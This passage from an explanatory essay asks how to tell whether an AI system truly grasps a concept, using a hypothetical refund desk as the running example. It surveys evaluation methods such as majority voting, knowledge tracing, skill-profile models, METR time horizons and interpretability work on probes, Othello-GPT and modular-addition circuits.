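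Nor does an occasional right answer show that a concept is there. Someone who guesses a number from one to six has a 52 per cent chance of being right at least once in four tries. A defender of an AI system could also dismiss any failure as a lapse, in which case no evidence would ever count against the claim that the system understands. The examiner should therefore decide in advance what each explanation predicts:

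| What the examiner does | If the system has the concept but makes slips | If the concept is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a question that it got wrong | Mostly right answers | The same mistake again, or guesses |
| Allows more time or presents the facts more clearly | Fewer mistakes | Little change |
| Gives more examples of the concept | Little change | Fewer mistakes |
| Sorts the mistakes by kind of case | Mistakes of every kind | Mistakes mostly of one kind |

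In Humanity's First Exam, letting models reason for longer helped much more on text questions than on pictures, so the mistakes on text look more like slips. The mistakes on pictures are harder to interpret, because a model could know what it means for a mug to have no steam and still fail to see the steam. An examiner could test this by describing the picture in words. If the model then counted the mugs correctly, the problem would be its vision, not its grasp of the concept.

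Mondorf and colleagues report a result that points the other way. When they trained a very small model, VARC, on the three worked examples from each task, it solved all ten new grids in only 2 per cent of tasks. When they trained it on 24 examples per task, it got 77.4 per cent of grids right and solved all ten in 58.3 per cent of tasks. If its success on each grid had been independent of the others, that accuracy would have produced complete solutions in only about 8 per cent of tasks. The extra examples seem to have taught the model rules it could apply consistently, which suggests it had previously learned only parts of them. This doesn't show that Qwen3.5-27B failed for the same reason, since that model learned each rule by reading three examples and the researchers didn't try giving it more.

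Other work that Mondorf and colleagues cite makes a simple verdict harder to reach. Beger, Yi and Mitchell found that models could state the rule of a grid puzzle correctly but apply it inconsistently when classifying examples, creating new ones or running the rule backwards. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that a model's activations could represent a concept even when its answer was wrong.

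Sensitivity to wording is the most difficult case. One could say that Qwen3 8B has learned the facts but some phrasings keep it from using them or, equally, that it hasn't learned the right rule, because the right rule wouldn't depend on irrelevant words. If a model contains both the correct rule and a cruder shortcut, and the wording affects which one it uses, there may be no simple answer to whether it has the concept.

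The shop doesn't need a general answer, because the diagnosis mainly helps it choose a remedy. A system that makes slips may only need more time or clearer records, while one with an incomplete concept needs retraining or a narrower licence. Until a remedy works, the shop should grade the system on its performance, because a wrong refund costs £95 whether it comes from a slip or from ignorance.

### What repeated tries can repair

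One possible remedy is to ask the system several times and take the majority verdict. If a question has two possible answers and the tries are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$A^3 + 3A^2(1 - A) = 3A^2 - 2A^3,$$

where $A$ is the chance of being right on one try. The first term covers three right answers and the second covers two.

| One try | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
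|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking a majority vote over three tries would raise SLIPS from 90 to 97.2 per cent, above the shop's standard of 94 per cent for £50 refunds. It would not help GAPS, which would get every hold wrong all three times. On questions that a system gets right less than half the time, voting makes it more likely to give the wrong answer.

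Varying the wording between tries should help more than repeating the same words, since the majority answer will then depend less on how the customer happened to phrase the complaint. But a majority vote can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Faghih and colleagues found that, for a typical model, the original wording gave the opposite result to most of the rewordings on about 15 per cent of the questions on misconceptions, and sometimes the original wording was the one the model got right.

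Voting also can't combine answers to different cases. Each of the ten grids in a task has its own solution, so a right answer to one grid can't outvote a wrong answer to another.

The shop can also use disagreement as a warning by letting the system act only when three tries agree and sending every other complaint to an employee. SLIPS would give the same verdict all three times on 73 per cent of complaints, and about one in 730 of those verdicts would be wrong. GAPS would give the same verdict all three times on every complaint, including the holds, so the shop would get no warning of its mistakes.

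## Estimating hidden mastery from answers

Designers of tutoring software also have to tell a slip from a missing skill. A pupil who gets one fraction wrong after three right may have misread it, and a pupil who gets the first one right may have guessed. Nobody can observe the skill directly, so the software uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the pupil has it, and moves the pupil on once that probability is high enough. *Latent mastery* is a skill inferred this way. The shop could grade its refund system the same way, and the method seems to need very few answers.

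### When a tutor moves a pupil on

Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced the classic method, *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, in 1995. As Cho, AlMamlook and Gharaibeh (2024) explain in *A Systematic Review of Knowledge Tracing and Large Language Models in Education*, it has four parameters for each skill:

| Parameter | Probability that the pupil |
|---|---|
| Prior, $L_0$ | has the skill before the first question |
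| Learning, $T$ | picks up the skill between one question and the next |
| Slip, $S$ | answers wrongly despite having the skill |
| Guess, $G$ | answers correctly without the skill |

Let $L$ be the current probability that the pupil has the skill. After a right or a wrong answer, the software replaces it with

$$L_{\text{right}} = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G} \quad \text{or} \quad L_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{LS}{LS + (1-L)(1-G)}.$$

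It then allows for the chance that the pupil has just learned the skill. If $L'$ is the result of the first step, the probability going into the next question is

$$L_{\text{next}} = L' + (1 - L')\,T.$$

The pupil usually moves on when this reaches 0.95.

A language model's weights stay fixed, so if every question starts a new conversation, the model can't learn from one to the next and $T$ is zero. Suppose the prior is 0.5, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. One right answer gives $0.45/(0.45 + 0.10)$, or 0.82, and a second gives 0.953. The arithmetic is easier in odds, because each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each wrong one divides them by 8:

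| Answers so far | Odds of mastery | Probability of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Right | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Right, right | 20.25 | 0.953 |
| Right, right, wrong | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| Right, right, wrong, right, right | 51 | 0.98 |

### Why two answers are enough

The refund system could therefore pass after two complaints, whereas a random test for rare errors takes several thousand. The difference arises because knowledge tracing assumes that a pupil either has the skill and is right 90 per cent of the time, or lacks it and is right 20 per cent of the time. Two right answers are good evidence against a success rate of 20 per cent but poor evidence against one of 70 per cent, which the method rules out in advance.

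Suppose instead that the system could have any accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, and that the shop starts by treating them all as equally likely. After $n$ right answers and no wrong ones, the probability that the system is right at least 90 per cent of the time is $1 - 0.9^{n+1}$. That is 27 per cent after two right answers, and it takes 28 right answers to reach 95 per cent.

The assumption also lets mediocre systems pass. A pure guesser has at most about a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 0.95, however many questions it answers. But a system that is right 60 per cent of the time will certainly reach it if the examiner keeps asking, because its answers fit the 90 per cent accuracy expected with mastery slightly better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so evidence for mastery slowly accumulates. With these parameters, any accuracy above 58 per cent is enough.

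Mastery is also not a high standard. A system with a 0.953 probability of mastery has only an 87 per cent chance of answering the next question correctly. Even if the shop knew for certain that the system had the skill, it would expect 90 per cent of answers to be correct, which is below the 94 per cent it needs for £50 refunds. A tutor can accept this because a pupil who moves on too soon can come back to the topic later.

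The shop could try to fix the problem by redefining mastery as a slip rate of one in 2,000. Two right answers would then put the probability of mastery at 0.96. This stricter definition is easier to satisfy because the only alternative in the method is still a system that fails four times in five.

### Parameters that fit equally well

The estimate also depends on guess and slip rates that someone has to choose or fit to data. In 2007 Joseph Beck and Kai-min Chang showed that very different parameters can predict the same share of correct answers. In one of their sets, 56 per cent of pupils start with the skill and nobody ever guesses correctly. In another, only 1 per cent start with it and guesses succeed 53 per cent of the time. Both predict that 53 per cent of pupils will get the first question right and that this share will then rise along the same curve.

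Shayan Doroudi and Emma Brunskill replied in 2017 that data can usually separate such sets after all, if researchers look at each pupil's sequence of answers instead of the class average. A version without learning shows why:

| | Prior 0.5, guess 0.2 | Prior 0.3, guess 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single answers that are right | 55% | 55% |
| Share of pupils with two right out of two | 42.5% | 35.5% |
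| Probability of mastery after two right answers | 0.953 | 0.68 |

The slip rate is 0.1 in both columns. Pairs of answers from a whole class would show which column is correct, but the shop has only one system, and that system's answers can't show how common mastery is among systems in general. The shop has to get the prior from elsewhere, and in this example the choice of parameters determines whether the system passes.

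Errors of this sort make the tutor pass pupils too early. Suppose the true guess rate is 0.4 but the tutor uses 0.2, with a prior of 0.5. About one in six of the pupils who pass after two correct answers will lack the skill, while the tutor would estimate one in 21. Corbett and Akshat Bhatnagar reported in 1997 that their programming tutor predicted pupils' later test results quite accurately but tended to overestimate them slightly.

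### Splitting a concept into skills

"Duplicate charges" is probably more than one skill. ORDERS, which understood purchases but not banks, would fit badly into a method that keeps a single probability for the whole concept. *Cognitive diagnosis models* instead estimate a profile of the skills a test-taker has and lacks. They start from a table, called a Q-matrix, that records which skills each question requires:

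| Question | Match payments to purchases | Tell a hold from a payment | Convert currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps, two payments | ✓ | – | – |
| One lamp, one payment, one hold | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| One order charged twice, at different exchange rates | ✓ | – | ✓ |

One of the simplest of these models is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Let $\alpha_k$ be 1 if the system has skill $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if question $j$ requires that skill and 0 if it doesn't. Then

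$$\eta_j = \prod_k \alpha_k^{\,q_{jk}} \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{right on } j) = (1 - s_j)^{\eta_j}\, g_j^{\,1 - \eta_j}.$$

The product $\eta_j$ is 1 if the system has every skill the question requires, and 0 otherwise. A system with all the required skills answers correctly unless it slips, while a system missing any of them answers correctly only by guessing.

Suppose the system answers the questions about the lamps and the exchange rates correctly but gets the one about the hold wrong. If the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2 and all eight possible profiles were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it can match payments to purchases is 87 per cent. The probability that it can convert currencies is 78 per cent, and that it can recognise a hold, 16 per cent. The shop can use these probabilities as grades and look into how the system handles holds, where the grade is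 low.

DINA assumes that a system with all the required skills can combine them. POOLED, which held both halves of the concept but never used them together, would be marked as having every skill and still refund the customer with two lamps and a hold. The shop would discover this only if its test included questions that need both halves, and DINA would then count the failures either as slips or as evidence of a missing skill.

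### Skill profiles of language models

Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, drew up such profiles for 30 language models, covering 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam. Doubao and Gemini had similar overall scores on an existing financial benchmark, but Doubao was strong on Chinese regulations, while Gemini was better on leases and debt restructuring. Many models were weak in areas that existing tests seldom cover, such as deferred tax.

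The three experts who wrote the questions agreed almost perfectly on which concept each question tested, but there were only three questions per concept. Taken alone, three right answers out of three are compatible with a system that gets 63 per cent of such questions wrong. The method also uses a model's answers on related concepts, which helps if models that know about leases also tend to know about deferred tax.

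Filling in the table by hand is slow, so Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, generated a first version automatically. They used a program that converts text to numbers, with similar questions getting similar numbers, to sort 903 hard mathematics problems into 28 groups, each standing for a skill. Then they revised the table using the answers of 2,765 models. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, too many for the usual calculation, so their method estimates each model's profile directly. The revision kept most of the original grouping, but the answers indicated that some problems needed an extra procedural skill and that others belonged under a different skill.

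Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these profiles in *SKILLEVAL*, which covers 3,811 models and 9,523 questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills each question needed, then merged the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. Three engineers checked a sample of 780 links between a skill and a question and accepted 84 per cent by majority vote.

A useful profile should come out the same if someone repeats the analysis. Arda and colleagues repeated theirs from different random starting points, and the skill grades had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For IRTNet, a rival method that describes each model by hundreds of unnamed abilities, the correlation was about zero. It rose only to between 0.10 and 0.43 even after the researchers rotated one run's results to fit another's as closely as possible. An examiner could hardly base a licence on an ability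 if its meaning changes when the analysis is repeated.

### Scales for questions and for models

*Item response theory*, the older method behind many school and university tests, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. A common version is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50 per cent. Examiners estimate the difficulties from a population's answers, so a new question has no difficulty until enough test-takers have tried it.

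*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Nature published in April 2026 after a 2025 preprint, avoids this by rating the questions themselves. Of its 18 rubrics, eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and locating relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4, though nobody has calibrated the levels against real populations.

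GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions. On a sample, its ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with a consensus of human raters, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. A 19th rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, because a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one that needs the same knowledge.

To find a model's ability in, say, natural science, the researchers take the questions at each level of that rubric and drop any that rate higher on another rubric. They plot how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* illustrates this with Llama-3.1-405B, whose ability in natural science was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times in the test would cut the model's average score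 from 62 to below 40 per cent, but leave its ability at 4.3.

### How well the profiles predict new answers

Researchers usually use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a profile forecasts unseen answers. For a randomly chosen pair of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUC is the probability that the forecast gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

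Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, also made such forecasts, using 35 mathematical abilities and 41 models. The studies used different models and questions, so the table shows how each method copes with unfamiliar material, not which is best:

| Method | Familiar questions, new answers | New questions, familiar benchmarks | New tasks or benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory, one ability | 0.86 | – | – |
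| IRTNet, 1,024 unnamed abilities | 0.82 | 0.75 | – |
| Arda and colleagues, 100 skills | 0.82 | 0.72 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 35 abilities | – | 0.80–0.89 | 0.77–0.86 |
| 18 demand scales | – | 0.84 | 0.81 for tasks, 0.75 for benchmarks |

Arda and colleagues tested the first three methods on the same data. On familiar questions, the older method, which estimates a single ability, did better than the one that estimates a profile of 100 skills, because it learns each question's difficulty separately. For the same reason, it can't be used on new questions. On those, IRTNet did slightly better than the 100-skill profile, so naming the skills also lowers performance slightly.

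The forecasts in the last row don't use the ability grades. They come from a separate predictor for each model, trained on the demand levels of thousands of questions and whether the model answered them correctly. The forecasts therefore show that demand levels help predict a model's mistakes, but they are less direct evidence for the grades. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The matching figure in the paper appears to be an AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, on tasks already represented in training.

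Suppose the system at the refund desk gets 100 of every thousand complaints wrong, and the shop sends the 200 that look riskiest to an employee. If the risk scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the shop would catch about 60 of the 100 mistakes with an AUC of 0.82, and the system would be right about 95 per cent of the time on the remaining complaints. With an AUC of 0.72, the shop would catch about 45 mistakes and the system would be right about 93 per cent of the time on the rest, which is below the standard. The fall in AUC from familiar to new questions could therefore decide whether the shop may issue a licence, and the shop hopes a grade will cover instalments, which are new.

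Predictions of averages look much better. Arda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between models' predicted and actual scores on new questions. That helps someone choosing between thousands of models, but even a forecast that gets every average right may not show which complaints the system will get wrong.

### Abilities read at 50 per cent

Test designers read a system's ability as the question difficulty at which it has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. They use that point because the curve of success against difficulty is steepest there, so a given number of questions locates it most precisely. The convention works for ranking models but is poorly suited to licensing them, since nobody would let a system issue refunds if half of them were wrong.

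The level at which a system becomes reliable depends on the slope of its curve as well as its ability. If the curve has the same form as in item response theory, with slope $a$, the chance of success reaches 94 per cent at a level $2.75/a$ below the ability. For an ability of 4.3, that is level 2.9 if the slope is 2 but level 1.5 if the slope is 1, so two systems with the same grade could need very different licences.

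A model may not be reliable enough to act even when its ability is well above the level a task requires. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, require only levels 2 and 1 respectively. The model gets 90.5 per cent of them right, which would not qualify it for £50 refunds.

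The best-known measure of this kind is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take a human expert. METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures, mostly on software tasks, and the 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

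Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two hours. On the type of curve METR fits, its odds of success equal eight hours divided by the length of the task. It would succeed 94 per cent of the time on tasks of about half an hour, and fail once in 2,000 attempts on tasks of about 14 seconds.

Those last two figures depend on a part of the curve that METR has hardly measured. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warned that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at 98 per cent success or more. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about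 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty, whereas METR's whole collection had about 230 tasks.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

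An average success rate of 50 per cent can also hide both SLIPS and GAPS. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which tasks fell into each group would be more useful for licensing than knowing the average.

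### From pupils to models

All these methods grew out of testing people, and some of their assumptions, such as that the list of skills is complete, are safer for people than for language models. A teacher who writes "recognises a hold" in the table has seen many pupils struggle with holds, but a language model may fail for a reason that isn't on the list. Suppose complaints about holds come with longer payment histories, and the system loses track of long histories. The table has no column for length, so the profile will wrongly show that the system doesn't understand holds, and training it on more examples of holds may not help. *General Scales* found a similar problem in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation that mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in the text.

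The demand scales are meant to address this by rating volume and unfamiliarity separately. Liu and colleagues use the models' answers to correct the table. Both methods improve on an unchecked list, but neither can add a column for a weakness that no test question exposes.

Another assumption is that next year's test-takers will resemble this year's. A school can reuse guess and slip rates because one class of twelve-year-olds is much like the next. A new AI model may be trained differently, and one release can fail where its successor succeeds, as happened with the overloaded beams. Arda and colleagues can profile a new model with 20 well-chosen questions about as accurately as with 100 random ones, but their method relies on question difficulties derived from older models. If different questions are difficult for the new model, its profile will be misleading. Abilities on the demand scales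 don't depend on which other models took the test, so a new release can't change an old model's grade, though the new release must still be tested itself.

The methods also assume that answers are independent of one another, given the system's mastery. If the shop asks the same question twice in the same words and the second answer just repeats the first, the probability of mastery should stay at 0.82 instead of rising to 0.953. Rewording the question helps, but then some apparent slips are partly reactions to the wording, and the slip rate will change if customers write differently from the examiner. Results also depend on the system's software and instructions. METR tries out different software on a small set of tasks before it measures a horizon, and the shop would need to recheck the grade whenever it rewrote the system's instructions.

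A quick diagnosis is still useful to the shop because the two possible mistakes have different costs. A 16 per cent probability that the system can recognise a hold is low enough to justify sending holds to an employee, and if the estimate is wrong, the shop loses £1 per referral. Letting the system refund holds would require more than a 95 per cent probability of mastery, so the shop would do better to spend its marking budget on a few hundred more complaints about holds.

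## Looking for the concept inside the network

Testing the refund system on a few hundred more complaints about holds would show how well it handles holds, but not how it will handle instalments, which the shop doesn't offer yet. Examining the system's network might help predict that. LOOK-UP and EQUATION both predict how far an object falls, and anyone who opened their files could see which one would work on new questions. Similarly, finding a rule in the network that compares completed payments with purchases would give the shop a reason to trust the system on instalments.

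A language model is stored as billions of unlabeled numbers, so researchers have to find the concept before they can check it. They usually start with a probe.

### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to read a concept from a network's activations. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the network distinguishes a temporary hold from a completed payment. An engineer would:

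1. Collect a few thousand payment records, half of them containing a hold, and label each one.
2. Run every record through the system and save the activations at one layer of the network, so that each record becomes a list of numbers, $x$.
3. Use most of these lists to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the score $w \cdot x + b$ positive for records with a hold and negative for the others.
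4. Calculate the score for the remaining records, which played no part in step 3, and count how often its sign is right. This is the held-out accuracy.

$w \cdot x$ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. In a layer of just three units, the weights might be 3, −2 and 0, with $b = -1$. A record with activations 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 then scores $2.7 - 0.4 - 1 = 1.3$, so the probe reports a hold. A record with activations 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 scores −1.3, so the probe reports none. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a record lies. This kind of probe is called *linear*. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

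The engineer has to choose the contrasting examples carefully. Beckmann and Queloz point out that texts about politicians are also about people and politics, so a probe trained on them may detect either of those instead. If every hold in the shop's records contains the word "pending", the probe may detect only that word.

### Who worked it out, the network or the probe?

A probe can have high held-out accuracy because the network has computed the concept or because the probe has computed it itself. Nanda describes the extreme case in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post about a network trained on a board game. A powerful enough probe could recover the original input from the activations and calculate the answer from scratch.

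Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. Then they trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which every word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

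| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when a probe has low selectivity, we can't tell whether it found the concept or exploited something else. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the concept is missing.

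A control task must be well designed to be useful. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives "love" the same random tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and looks little like real language. Researchers now try to fit the control to whatever a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer when patched in. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama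 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes can thus pass a fairly strict check in language models of moderate size.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network *uses* the concept. Activations can contain information that nothing later in the network depends on, just as the shop's records may include a customer's browser language even though it doesn't affect any refund. Dalton's small model may be an example. A probe could read the carried digits from its activations, but swapping those digits almost never changed the sum in the way the school method predicts.

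Swapping the digits was an *intervention*. In an intervention, the researcher alters the activations partway through the computation, lets the network finish, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the concept. At the refund desk, an engineer could leave a payment record unchanged but shift the activations from "hold" to "completed payment". If the system relies on that distinction, it should now issue a refund it would otherwise have refused.

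### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds a square, because a disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

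*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

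The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer, while non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. On the untrained network, non-linear probes had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, so the probes alone don't explain the low error on the trained one.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used this board by altering its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edit cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. It also worked on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those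 positions, so this second result is the kind of evidence the shop wants about instalments.

The failure of the linear probes turned out to be the researchers' mistake. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. These were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent. Since the rules are the same for both players, "mine" and "yours" are more useful than colours for finding legal moves. An edit now required only adding a multiple of the probe's direction $d$ to the activations:

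$$x' = x + \alpha d.$$

This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when the researchers changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a similar case involving multiplication on a number circle. The network's method looked very complicated when researchers analysed it with a mathematical tool suited to addition, but simple when they used the equivalent tool for multiplication. Similarly, the refund system might have no readable direction for "duplicate" but a clear one for "more payments than purchases".

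Othello-GPT also seems to rely less on its internal board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where their probes got the whole board right with the earliest layer where the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. This became more common as the game went on, and the probes became less accurate. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the internal board after move 30 still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it. The most likely explanation is that two methods were running together. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* likewise found that board information affected the moves only in certain layers and at certain lengths of game.

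Other networks also encode the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### A network that stopped memorising

The Othello probes found what the network tracks, but not the full calculation that turns a board into a move. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) traced one from start to finish in a tiny network that adds numbers modulo 113, where numbers wrap round at 113 as hours wrap round at 12, so 55 + 71 makes 13.

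There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This sudden late improvement is called *grokking*.

The network had learned to add by turning. It treats each number as an angle, so that 55 steps and then 71 steps round a circle of 113 end at step 13. For every possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$, it computes

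$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. If $k$ is 1, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore combines five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

The researchers first noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activations, then followed the trigonometry through its layers. The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. They also used *ablation*, disabling part of a network to see what it contributes. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. Both results would be hard to explain if the network were using some other method.

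Ablation also showed when the method developed. The network first memorised its training examples. It then formed a correct general method but still failed most new sums. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers badly hampered the general method at this stage. Finally, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Someone looking inside the network could have forecast this improvement when a behavioural test would have found only failure. However, the researchers could design their measures only because they already knew how the finished method worked.

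The result also applies only to networks trained in much the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that different training settings can lead to different circuits for the same sums. If the same is true of refund systems, inspectors would have to start again whenever the developer retrained the model.

### Concepts, states of the world, principles

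Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to support the three kinds of understanding they distinguish, which they arrange in tiers:

| Tier | What it might be at the refund desk | Main evidence | What changing the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | One representation for "charged twice" and "double billed" | A direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet | Amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge |
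| States of the world | A running record of which payments have gone through | The board in Othello-GPT | Editing a disc changed the predicted moves |
| Principles | A procedure that compares payments with purchases | The circuit for addition modulo 113 | Removing it reduced performance to chance |

The Golden Gate Bridge direction became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about how the model uses the direction in an ordinary conversation, because the value was so far outside the normal range.

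The researchers found this direction with a *sparse autoencoder*. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have units, so a single unit may help represent dozens of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of features, with a penalty for using many features at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, and nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

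Researchers disagree about how often this works. According to Beckmann and Queloz, features may not carry over to text that differs from the autoencoder's training data, one concept may split across several features, and people may misread what a feature represents. They also cite a study that found sparse autoencoders can produce apparently interpretable features from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers have proposed remedies, but for now a feature labelled "temporary hold" needs the same checks as a probe.

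The most detailed evidence is for principles, but it comes from the smallest network. In large models, researchers have found circuits for narrower tasks, such as comparing two numbers or judging when a line of text is about to run out of room. Beckmann and Queloz are also cautious about Othello-GPT, which they call a "fruit fly" experiment. Its world has 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information, while the refund desk has to deal with missing records and customers who lie.

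### Which mechanism decides?

The cruder mechanisms that remain alongside the better ones matter more than the tiers in deciding whether to license action. Large models contain what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of general procedures, memorised text and crude shortcuts, many of which run at once and contribute to the same answer.

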